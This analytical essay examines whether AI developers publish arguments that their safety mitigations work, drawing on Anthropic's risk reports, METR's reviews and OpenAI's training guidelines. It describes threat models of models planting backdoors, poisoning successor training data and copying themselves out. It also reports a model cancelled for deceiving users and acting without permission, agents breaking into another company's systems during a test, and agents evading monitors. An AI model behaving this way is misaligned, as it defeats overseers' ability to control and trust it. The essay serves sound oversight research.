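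After finding the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search all 133 million conversations. iXBT reports that the search flagged 1,197 of them, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use, though that finding depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. The practical harm was probably small, because the contractors were vetted and far fewer than the public. In a separate incident that April, Anthropic learned that several contractors had obtained a key giving them direct access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most powerful. That model ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

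In February, when Anthropic called the risk from known weapons very low, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A reader who checked every test result then would not have found the flaw, because the tests were sound and the filter was missing from part of the traffic. Anthropic concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. The episode weakens the company's argument, but it is also a point in favour of having published one, because Anthropic wrote down its assumptions in 2025 and outsiders can identify which one failed.

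### The argument about misaligned models

A model pursuing unintended goals is a harder case than a human attacker, because the developer cannot pay people to find out whether the model has a hidden motive. In February, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, because earlier models had given little reason to expect them and tests of its behaviour had found none. The company added that the model wasn't capable enough to undermine those tests and had only a limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace. Anthropic then brought in monitoring and security when it considered eight ways the model could do damage, such as planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company.

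By August, Anthropic had reorganised the case into eight numbered claims and given mitigations a larger role. It argues that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed, it claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The case therefore relies on a separate claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

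For illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a severe hidden goal, and a 60% chance that the mitigations stop it from causing a catastrophe. The remaining chance of catastrophe is at most 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%, so the mitigations have reduced the risk by a factor of 2.5. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead of 1%, the remaining chance is at most 2%, which is higher than the 1% in the first case before any mitigations. Anthropic states its claims in words, so a reader has to guess which of these cases it has in mind. But a reader can tell from the wording how far the company trusts each mitigation, which a plain list of mitigations would not show.

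Anthropic also lists ways it may be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, those abilities might grow suddenly with scale, and models might detect tests more often than it thinks. According to iXBT, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report's honesty. The review judged the report mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A company's own model cannot replace an independent reviewer, especially on whether that model is safe, but these criticisms are specific and unflattering enough to be useful.

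### METR's review of the case on automated research

METR, an outside reviewer, examined one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The concern is that a model able to do this could speed up technical progress, especially in AI, faster than anyone could keep it safe. Anthropic based its argument on the models' lack of capability rather than on mitigations, so the review doesn't show whether Anthropic's filters or monitoring work. It does test how well a published argument holds up under close outside review.

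METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents would have chosen this answer whether they put the chance at 45% or at one in a thousand, so even unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was very low.

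Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them directly to clarify. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It considered the published summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objected that questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result towards lower risk.

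The wording of the survey could have had the same effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next level of protection, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about whether people can judge how AI affects their own productivity, which it doubted after running controlled trials with programmers.

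METR also questioned the reasoning around the survey. Anthropic treated automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without automating research completely. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to consider the risk low, which is the inference the section depends on.

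Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claims that it had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also shared private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not enough. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance", use neutral wording and include more people.

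The review began on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement and let the team question its staff in a shared channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two versions, one about the report as it stood and an updated one that accounted for the corrections METR expected. The terms of the review gave Anthropic a good deal of control. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. It could also veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR could have told readers if it had.

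Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review be published, but this review endorsed the company's conclusion, and the veto would matter most for one that did not.

### OpenAI's specification for a safety case

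OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. They describe what developers ought to do and don't argue that OpenAI's mitigations work, so they include no test results for a particular model and no conclusion about how much risk remains.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI wants developers to penalise models that cheat on their training tasks and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. It also wants developers to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to evade the people monitoring it. Developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train, and keep tamper-proof records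 of what the models do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed them completely would still have no argument that a deployed filter against biological misuse works.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) names the senior managers who would review the documentation, each with a veto, as the research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who run the training would also answer for the safety documentation in their performance reviews. This gives people inside the company a reason to take the argument seriously. However, none of the reviewers is an outsider, and the value of a veto depends on the standard its holder applies. OpenAI also asks for live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it misses few harmful actions, but "high" could mean catching 90% of them or 99.9%.

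In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that fully implementing OpenAI's guidelines would put developers "miles ahead" of present practice. He doubts that even all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he shares Collman and colleagues' worry about listing risks one by one. The guidelines do include the completeness of residual risk, but completeness is hard to prove, and OpenAI says it doubts that an AI safety case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation.

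OpenAI moved in this direction after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. These commitments are firmer than those in most frameworks, but they concern speed and cost. An efficacy argument would also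 need the share of dangerous actions that the monitors catch.

In the same week as the guidelines, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, the company said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. So OpenAI's tests can stop a release, and a published safety case would also state how much deception it takes to do so.

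By December, OpenAI's leaders had proposed something closer to a general requirement. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), on the Greek site InfoCom, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested requiring companies to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit of capability. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the values it published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Unless developers can agree on when a model has passed a limit, they will disagree about when they have to argue that their safeguards are adequate.

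The promises that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made in their 2025 frameworks are not public arguments that their mitigations work, though any of the three companies may have published one since. The comparison below therefore covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Which risks, and what prompted the arguments

Anthropic's most detailed argument is about biological misuse, where it can hire people to attack a filter and count how often they succeed. Its argument about misaligned models is just as carefully organised but has fewer numbers, and in February it argued that automated research did not yet need a strong mitigation. The February Risk Report has no separate section on cyberattacks, although a model's hacking ability led OpenAI to tighten its controls that summer. Developers choose which risk to argue about first, and a good argument about one risk does not cover the others.

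Anthropic also published its arguments under a policy it had written in advance, while OpenAI wrote its guidelines after its own agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's policy required the 2025 report once the company applied the stronger protections, and it required the Risk Reports on a schedule. Anthropic notes that the February report may meet some legal requirements, but it did not design the report to cover them fully. The arguments published under the policy concern actual models, and in one of them Anthropic had to report its own eleven-month lapse. OpenAI has so far responded to the incident by describing the arguments it thinks developers should make.

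## Testing the explanation that the science is immature

Anthropic argued in most detail about the risk it could measure best, as one would expect if immature science were holding developers back. On this explanation, a developer can measure a filter's failure rate in a test but has no accepted way to estimate from that rate the risk that remains once the filter is in use. A careful company would then list its mitigations without making claims about the remaining risk.

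Frontier AI has no standard for how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but older industries do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software.

Some companies give this explanation themselves. Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere, which left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its framework because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity". Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and set no acceptable level of risk for them.

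Immature science probably explains part of the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. But it distinguishes this lack of consensus from practices that conflict with established risk management and from poor implementation of practices that experts already agree on. Immature science would excuse a developer only where consensus is lacking.

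### How many tests a rare failure needs

Even a model that rarely fails can fail every day if it has many users. If it receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, it will produce one such answer a day on average. Developers therefore need evidence of very low failure rates, and a test without any failures is weak evidence of this unless the test is very large.

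Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a rate of 3 in 1,000 is still possible. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 tests and no failures. If a single test fails, they need about 47,000.

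A developer can run 30,000 automated prompts cheaply, but human attackers cost much more. The 405 red-teamers who attacked an early version of Anthropic's filter spent more than seven hours each on average. At that rate, 30,000 of them would need over 220,000 hours, or about 110 years of one person's full-time work. None of the 405 found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the share of such people who could find one in the same time is 3/405, or 0.7%. About seven successes among a thousand similar attackers would still be consistent with the test.

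The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the testers recognise every failure. Anthropic made its 10,000 automated prompts from only 25 questions, so they were far from 10,000 independent samples of what an attacker might ask. Failures are hard to recognise when there are too many answers for people to read and another AI model has to grade them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned about these automated judges in a November 2026 paper. A judge may, for example, rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

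Newer methods need far fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

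They then estimated the rates with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and sampled from it. They weighted each harmful answer by the real model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's probability. For example, if the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the real rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples.

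In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each query would produce a given harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these chances rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast risks across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the researchers, so at least one developer knows the method well.

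Both methods make rare failures much easier to measure, but the results depend on which queries the testers use. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries, as long as these resembled the tested ones, but an attacker will look for queries that don't.

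### Attackers who adapt and safeguards that fail together

A statistical bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public produced over 60,000 successful prompt injections. Anthropic's November paper adds that many safety tests use a single prompt, while a real user can get the same information by gradually changing the context over several prompts. It recommends having a second AI model play the user, and failing the tested model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. This test is more realistic, but it covers only the attacks that the second model can produce.

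A developer can deal with this without claiming that its safeguards will hold forever. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), sets out an argument that a hypothetical developer could make for its filter and other safeguards. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The hypothetical developer claims that its testers will notice a weakness early enough for it to repair the safeguards or restrict access, within about a month, before risk exceeds a stated limit.

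To support this, the testers keep working after the release and search black markets and social media for new jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer must also estimate how much risk could arise if the safeguards suddenly failed and stayed broken for the whole month. This claim is more modest than a claim of permanent safety, and a developer can gather evidence for it by timing its own repairs.

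Developers usually rely on several safeguards, so they also need to know how often these fail together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes one way this can happen. A model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply if the user breaks it into steps. The same trick can defeat a classifier built by prompting a language model, because each step looks harmless. A developer therefore can't simply multiply the two safeguards' failure rates to work out how often both will fail.

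The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and in combination. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, while combined tests measure joint failures directly. But if the combined system works well, joint failures will be rare, and testers will again need tens of thousands of attempts to estimate how often they occur.

### Models that recognise tests

More testing doesn't help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Thirty thousand tests without a failure would then show only that the model rarely fails in tests. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model behaves in their evaluation as it does in real use. This assumption is often reasonable for a filter against human attackers, since much of the protection comes from separate classifiers with a narrow task. But if the model may be hiding its own aims, the assumption is close to what the developer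 is trying to prove. The Frontier Model Forum says work remains to be done on evaluation methods that are reliable even for deceptive models.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing the monitor instead of the model's honesty. According to Business Standard, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it had tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable those systems. A monitor's score on these incidents doesn't depend on whether a model would choose to misbehave during the test. But recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so a monitor that catches 95% of them may catch a much smaller share of those that nobody noticed.

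### From test results to residual risk

Even a perfect measurement of a filter would not account for the attackers. Clymer and colleagues include them in an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI assistant adds to the existing risk. Red-teamers first measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer adds this time to the time a novice with the assistant's help would need to cause harm, then asks how many novices would persist that long.

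Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand novices a year begin an attempt, and that each one who persists to the end has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without the assistant, the work takes a year and only 100 people persist, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. An assistant without safeguards cuts the work to a month, so all thousand persist and the expected number rises to 1. Now suppose a red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes three more months. That result would be the same whether 100 or 600 of the novices were willing to work for four months, but the risk would differ. With 100, the expected number falls back to 0.1, and the assistant adds no risk. With 600, it is 0.6, and more than half of the added risk remains.

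Nobody has a good record of how long would-be attackers persist, so Clymer and colleagues would estimate it by surveying experts on the threat. Those experts could easily be wrong by a factor of six. A developer has some evidence of its own in blocked requests and closed accounts, but these cover only the attackers it noticed.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the results of human trials depend on who takes part and what resources they have. A trial with novices may therefore show little about attackers who are trained virologists. The paper also calls the evaluation field "methodologically immature" and notes that assessments are often opaque. The opacity, at least, isn't a scientific problem, because a developer can describe how it ran even a poor test.

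Uncertainty also accumulates when a conclusion depends on several claims. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case on cyberattacks, in which seven independent components all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. Clymer and colleagues' outline depends on eleven basic claims. If these were independent and each warranted 95% confidence, confidence in the whole argument would be 57%.

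This doesn't mean a 43% chance of catastrophe, because the risk may still be small even if one of the claims is wrong and the argument no longer proves that the risk is below the limit. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent lines of evidence for the same claim could improve the result. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying improved the safety case because it made them look for doubts and decide which mattered most.

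Other researchers are more optimistic about estimating the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls the analysis of residual risk "feasible" for frontier AI, though imperfect. It proposes breaking a risk into steps, adding safeguards where risk remains, and having a named risk owner decide whether to accept the rest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) publishes initial estimates of how much AI increases the risk of cyberattacks, separating the attackers' chance of success from the damage a successful attack does. The paper still calls AI risk management "a nascent science" and offers its estimates so that others can criticise and improve them.

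The Frontier Model Forum's account of the field falls between these views. The Forum says that some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn test results into estimates of residual risk. They combine data on how hard the safeguards are to bypass with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would keep trying. They can then vary each input to see which affects the result most. The Forum also says that some developers have begun to write down their claims, evidence and assumptions, and cites Anthropic's 2025 report on its filter as an example.

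The Forum represents the companies that state mitigations without arguing that they work, so it has some interest in describing the methods as immature. But it doesn't claim that inferring risk from test results is impossible. The research supports a narrower version of the explanation, which is that developers can argue that their mitigations work against misuse but can't make the argument precise. Even a rough argument is much harder to support for a model that may be deceiving its testers.

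### The grey zone

A developer can use all of these methods and still be unable to show whether the risk is low or high. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that its model was too weak to help someone make a weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

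This zone can be wide because the two conclusions need different evidence. A developer can no longer conclude that the risk is low once its model does well on tests of dangerous knowledge. To show that the risk is high, someone would have to demonstrate that people can use that knowledge to do something very difficult, and few trials have tested this. A developer could spend years unable to draw either conclusion while its models improve.

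The grey zone explains why an honest developer might not publish a confident conclusion. It doesn't explain as well why the developer would publish no reasoning at all, because being in the grey zone is a finding the developer could report. Readers would learn much more from "We can't rule out that our model gives novices significant help, and here is why" than from a list of filters.

### What the framework scores suggest

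If immature science is the main obstacle, frameworks should be weakest where measurement is hardest. Some of the scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this well. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the best company scored 30%. Developers can draw on decades of ordinary cybersecurity to protect model weights, and the best score there was 74%. They have no comparable tradition for safeguards against misuse, where the best score was 40%.

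The comparison between governance and risk analysis fits this explanation less well. Governance covers questions such as who owns a risk, who audits the work and whether the board oversees it. Banks and nuclear operators settled most of these long ago. Risk analysis covers acceptable levels of risk and the thresholds meant to keep a model within them. The ceiling in the table is again the score a company would get if it copied the best provisions from all twelve frameworks.

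| Area | Median | Ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one possible reading, that governance may be an adoption problem, because most companies haven't taken up the good practices that exist, while risk analysis may be an innovation problem, because nobody may yet have developed good practices to copy. The two ceilings support this reading.

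But the median score for governance is only three points higher than the median for risk analysis. If immature science were the main reason that frameworks are thin, the gap should be much larger, because companies need no new science to improve their governance. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Seven scored 0% for internal audit, including Amazon, which has well-established corporate governance. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, although a company could promise this without doing any experiments.

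Immature science also does not easily explain changes between versions of a framework. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions, and the third replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The difficulty of measuring AI risk would not make the councils harder to name, though the company may have kept them and simplified the text.

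A defender of the explanation could fairly reply that a company might neglect internal audit for one reason and efficacy arguments for another. The governance scores show that something besides immature science keeps frameworks thin, but not that the same thing explains the missing arguments. Companies may also have good governance that they don't document.

The scores within risk analysis are therefore more useful, and companies could also fix some of the omissions there without new science. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside views on how much risk to accept, though a company can seek them before it has any test results. It can also say how bad an outcome it is trying to prevent. xAI did this for misuse, giving a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Choosing a tolerable probability for that outcome is a value judgement, and better measurement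 would only help check whether the company had kept to it.

The low ceiling for risk analysis is also weaker evidence of a scientific limit than it appears. It reflects the best of what twelve companies put in their frameworks, and the science may allow much better. None of the twelve frameworks had both a numerical limit on risk and a procedure for comparing test results with it, but Clymer and colleagues' example does. They consider their method practical for developers and suggest versions that take less work. They tried it only on a hypothetical developer, so a real one might find it harder to use, but it could start from their example.

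The difference between companies also counts against this explanation. Anthropic published a full argument for its filter in 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind could draw on much the same published research. Better private research may have made this easier for Anthropic, but it had to use the same uncertain estimates of attackers as anyone else.

### Publishing a weak argument

Immature science should make a developer's argument weaker, but it isn't obvious why the developer should leave the argument out. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim held with low confidence and a weaker claim held with higher confidence. A developer that can't show its model poses no risk of cyberattacks might still be able to show that the chance of damage above some amount is at most a stated percentage. If it can't defend even a percentage, it can publish a range and say which assumption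 makes it so wide.

In the invented example above, the developer could report a range of 0.1 to 0.6 expected successes a year and explain that the range depends on how many novices would persist for four months. Readers would then know that another thousand tests of the filter would help less than better evidence about attackers, which a criminologist who had studied such people might be able to supply.

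Developers have respectable reasons for not publishing a risk estimate with a range. A precise-looking number can mislead readers who remember it and forget the range. The range may also be too wide to help anyone decide whether to release the model, for example if it runs from one catastrophe in ten years to one in a million years. Estimates for a model that may be hiding its aims could easily be this wide.

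These are reasons to avoid false precision, but a developer can avoid it and still publish its reasoning in words. It can describe the attacker it has in mind, say which safeguards it tested together, and list the assumptions it couldn't check. Anthropic's 2025 report gave no probability of catastrophe, yet readers could still find its weakest steps. METR criticised an overly broad answer in Anthropic's staff survey, which Anthropic can fix without any scientific advance. METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had made an argument that depended on the survey.

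A developer that keeps a weak argument to itself also slows the science. Outside researchers can't correct an estimate they haven't seen, and they learn less about which measurements would be most useful. A developer held back only by poor methods would have good reason to publish its uncertainties and ask for help. It would have less reason if it had promised to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, because a candid account of their weaknesses might oblige it to delay a release. That is a problem of incentives, which better measurement might worsen by showing more clearly that the safeguards fall short.

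## Testing the explanation that secrecy is needed

A developer may have a complete argument that its mitigations work and keep it private because it thinks publication would do harm. The argument could help attackers get past the safeguards, reveal trade secrets to rivals, or contain biological or hacking knowledge that is dangerous in itself. All three are good reasons to withhold particular passages, but a company can publish most of the argument without the sensitive detail, so they are much weaker reasons to withhold all of it.

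### What each reason covers

| Reason for secrecy | What a company could fairly withhold | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Helping attackers | Working jailbreaks, topics on which the filter is weak, the signals that lead to a closed account | The safeguard threshold, the overall failure rate, the hours testers needed, the speed of repairs |
| Trade secrets | Training data and methods, the design and running cost of the filter | What the filter should stop, how testers attacked it, the results, the assumptions about attackers |
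| Dangerous knowledge | The steps of an attack, the test questions and answers, software flaws that nobody has fixed | The kind of attacker, the number of questions, the scores, the experts' conclusion |

Whichever reason for secrecy applied, the company could also publish the level of risk it accepts, its conclusion about how much risk remains after mitigation, and an outside reviewer's conclusions. Someone planning an attack gains nothing from learning that the company accepts a risk of one catastrophe in 500 years.

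Failure rates are a harder case, because publishing an average is usually harmless but publishing a breakdown may not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter covers ten dangerous topics and blocks every request on nine of them and 90% of requests on the tenth, or 99% overall. An attacker who would accept any of the ten and picks among them at random needs 100 attempts on average to get through. If the company publishes the rate for each topic, he can go straight to the weakest one and needs only ten. If the company closes accounts after five harmful attempts, he then needs two or three accounts instead of about twenty. The company could publish the 99% and give the breakdown to a reviewer, who could tell readers whether the filter has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show.

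Trade secrecy is the easiest of these reasons to apply too broadly, since almost any technical detail might interest a rival. But a rival can't copy a filter from its error rates. Anthropic published those rates for its 2025 filter, including how often it blocked harmless biology questions, which is probably the worse figure for sales. It kept the details of its biological threat models internal, but readers don't need to know what questions a non-expert would ask to follow its claim that the non-expert would need prolonged help.

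In the same report, Anthropic also said it withheld material because the internal version contains "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Unfinished analysis isn't dangerous in the way a working jailbreak is. A company may not want people to rely on it, but could publish it and label it as preliminary.

### Whether disclosure weakens a defence

Security specialists have long disagreed about how much a defender should reveal. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and changing a key is much easier than replacing the system. Many engineers have since concluded more broadly that a defence is weak if it works only while its design stays secret. Publishing a design also lets outsiders look for flaws that the designers missed.

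On this view, an AI company gains little from secrecy. Anyone with an account can send requests and learn from the refusals, so determined attackers will find the weak points whether or not the company describes them. Secrecy hinders attackers less than it hinders honest researchers, who may lose their accounts if they run the same tests.

The case for secrecy is that filters, unlike ciphers, become weaker when their details are published. An attacker has no practical way past a good cipher without the key, but a filter has no key, and everyone involved expects it to have holes. It works by making the holes slow and difficult to find, so a document that points to them removes some of the protection. The attacker in the example could have found the weak topic by himself, but he would have used up many more accounts and given the company more chances to notice him. Publishing a report on monitoring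 for misaligned models carries a further risk. Developers train models on public text, so a later model could learn from the report which of its actions nobody checks.

The balance also depends on whether the defender can repair the damage. Software companies commonly ask people who find a flaw to report it privately and publish only once it is fixed. An AI developer can treat jailbreaks the same way, since it can repair a filter within days. Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, which justifies more secrecy about how a company guards them.

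This disagreement is mainly about designs and weak points. An argument that a mitigation works refers to some of these, but it consists mostly of claims, results and assumptions. Even a strong believer in secrecy has little reason to hide, for example, the claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks.

The scores of the twelve frameworks also fit this explanation poorly. If companies stayed silent to avoid helping attackers, they should say least about protecting model weights. But Stelling and colleagues found that the best scores were higher for protecting weights than for safeguards against misuse, both for the measures themselves and for proof that they are sufficient.

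### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic marks its redactions and has let outsiders read the full text of some reports, so its documents are good evidence of what a developer withholds in practice. Anthropic said it redacted text from its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosure.

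The redactions were fairly small, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that both grounds for redaction applied, and thought the details would plausibly help competitors.

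Only the redactions about differences between models affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had used the redacted information to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from one model to the next. METR agreed that the figures should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final version states that METR received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Claude Opus 4. Other companies could likewise keep such figures secret while telling readers that they exist and who has seen them.

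Anthropic gave the same two grounds for withholding five passages from the public version of its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It thought that publishing any of the passages would disadvantage Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding. However, Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little disadvantage.

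Most of these redactions therefore protected Anthropic's business rather than its defences. In a report on biological weapons, a larger share might protect defences, since the report would contain more that an attacker could use.

Anthropic withheld an entire appendix from its wider Risk Report of the same month, listing it in the table of contents only as redacted. The report still includes a rating for each risk, the mitigations behind each rating and an appendix on how the company protects its model weights. Anthropic also redacted an incident from the August 2026 report. The Next Web lists that incident and the missing external review among the things that would settle open questions about the report. Omitting an incident could be more serious than omitting a training detail, because a mitigation may have failed in that incident.

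Anthropic gave the text it redacted from the public versions of its sabotage reports to its technical employees as well as its internal review team. For the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said that some external reviewers would also see the redacted text and that it would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

### What the rules allow

Anthropic's current policy lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended. Legal obligations include contracts with third parties, so Anthropic can create a ground for secrecy by signing an agreement. The company promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

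SB 53, California's law on transparency at frontier AI developers, lets a developer redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer can't redact an analysis just because it is embarrassing or preliminary. It has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the permitted concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

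The redaction rules in both the law and the policy apply to text that a company has written and then removed. If a company never writes an estimate of residual risk, these rules don't require it to tell readers that the estimate is missing.

Anthropic's policy also shows that a company can keep a report from the public and still let reviewers read it. The company promises to share each full report with at least 200 employees. In a full external review, it would remove only what the law forbids it to share or it must withhold to maintain its legal rights. It says it would not redact something just because it is sensitive or might leak. When 200 employees can read a report, showing it to a few outsiders bound by confidentiality adds little risk.

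However, Anthropic requires itself to hold such a review only in narrow cases. One condition is that the redactions are significant, and its own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust judge whether they are. GovAI objects that Anthropic decides what to redact and is in effect "grading its own homework". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that the Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so. He thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

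### What readers with private access found

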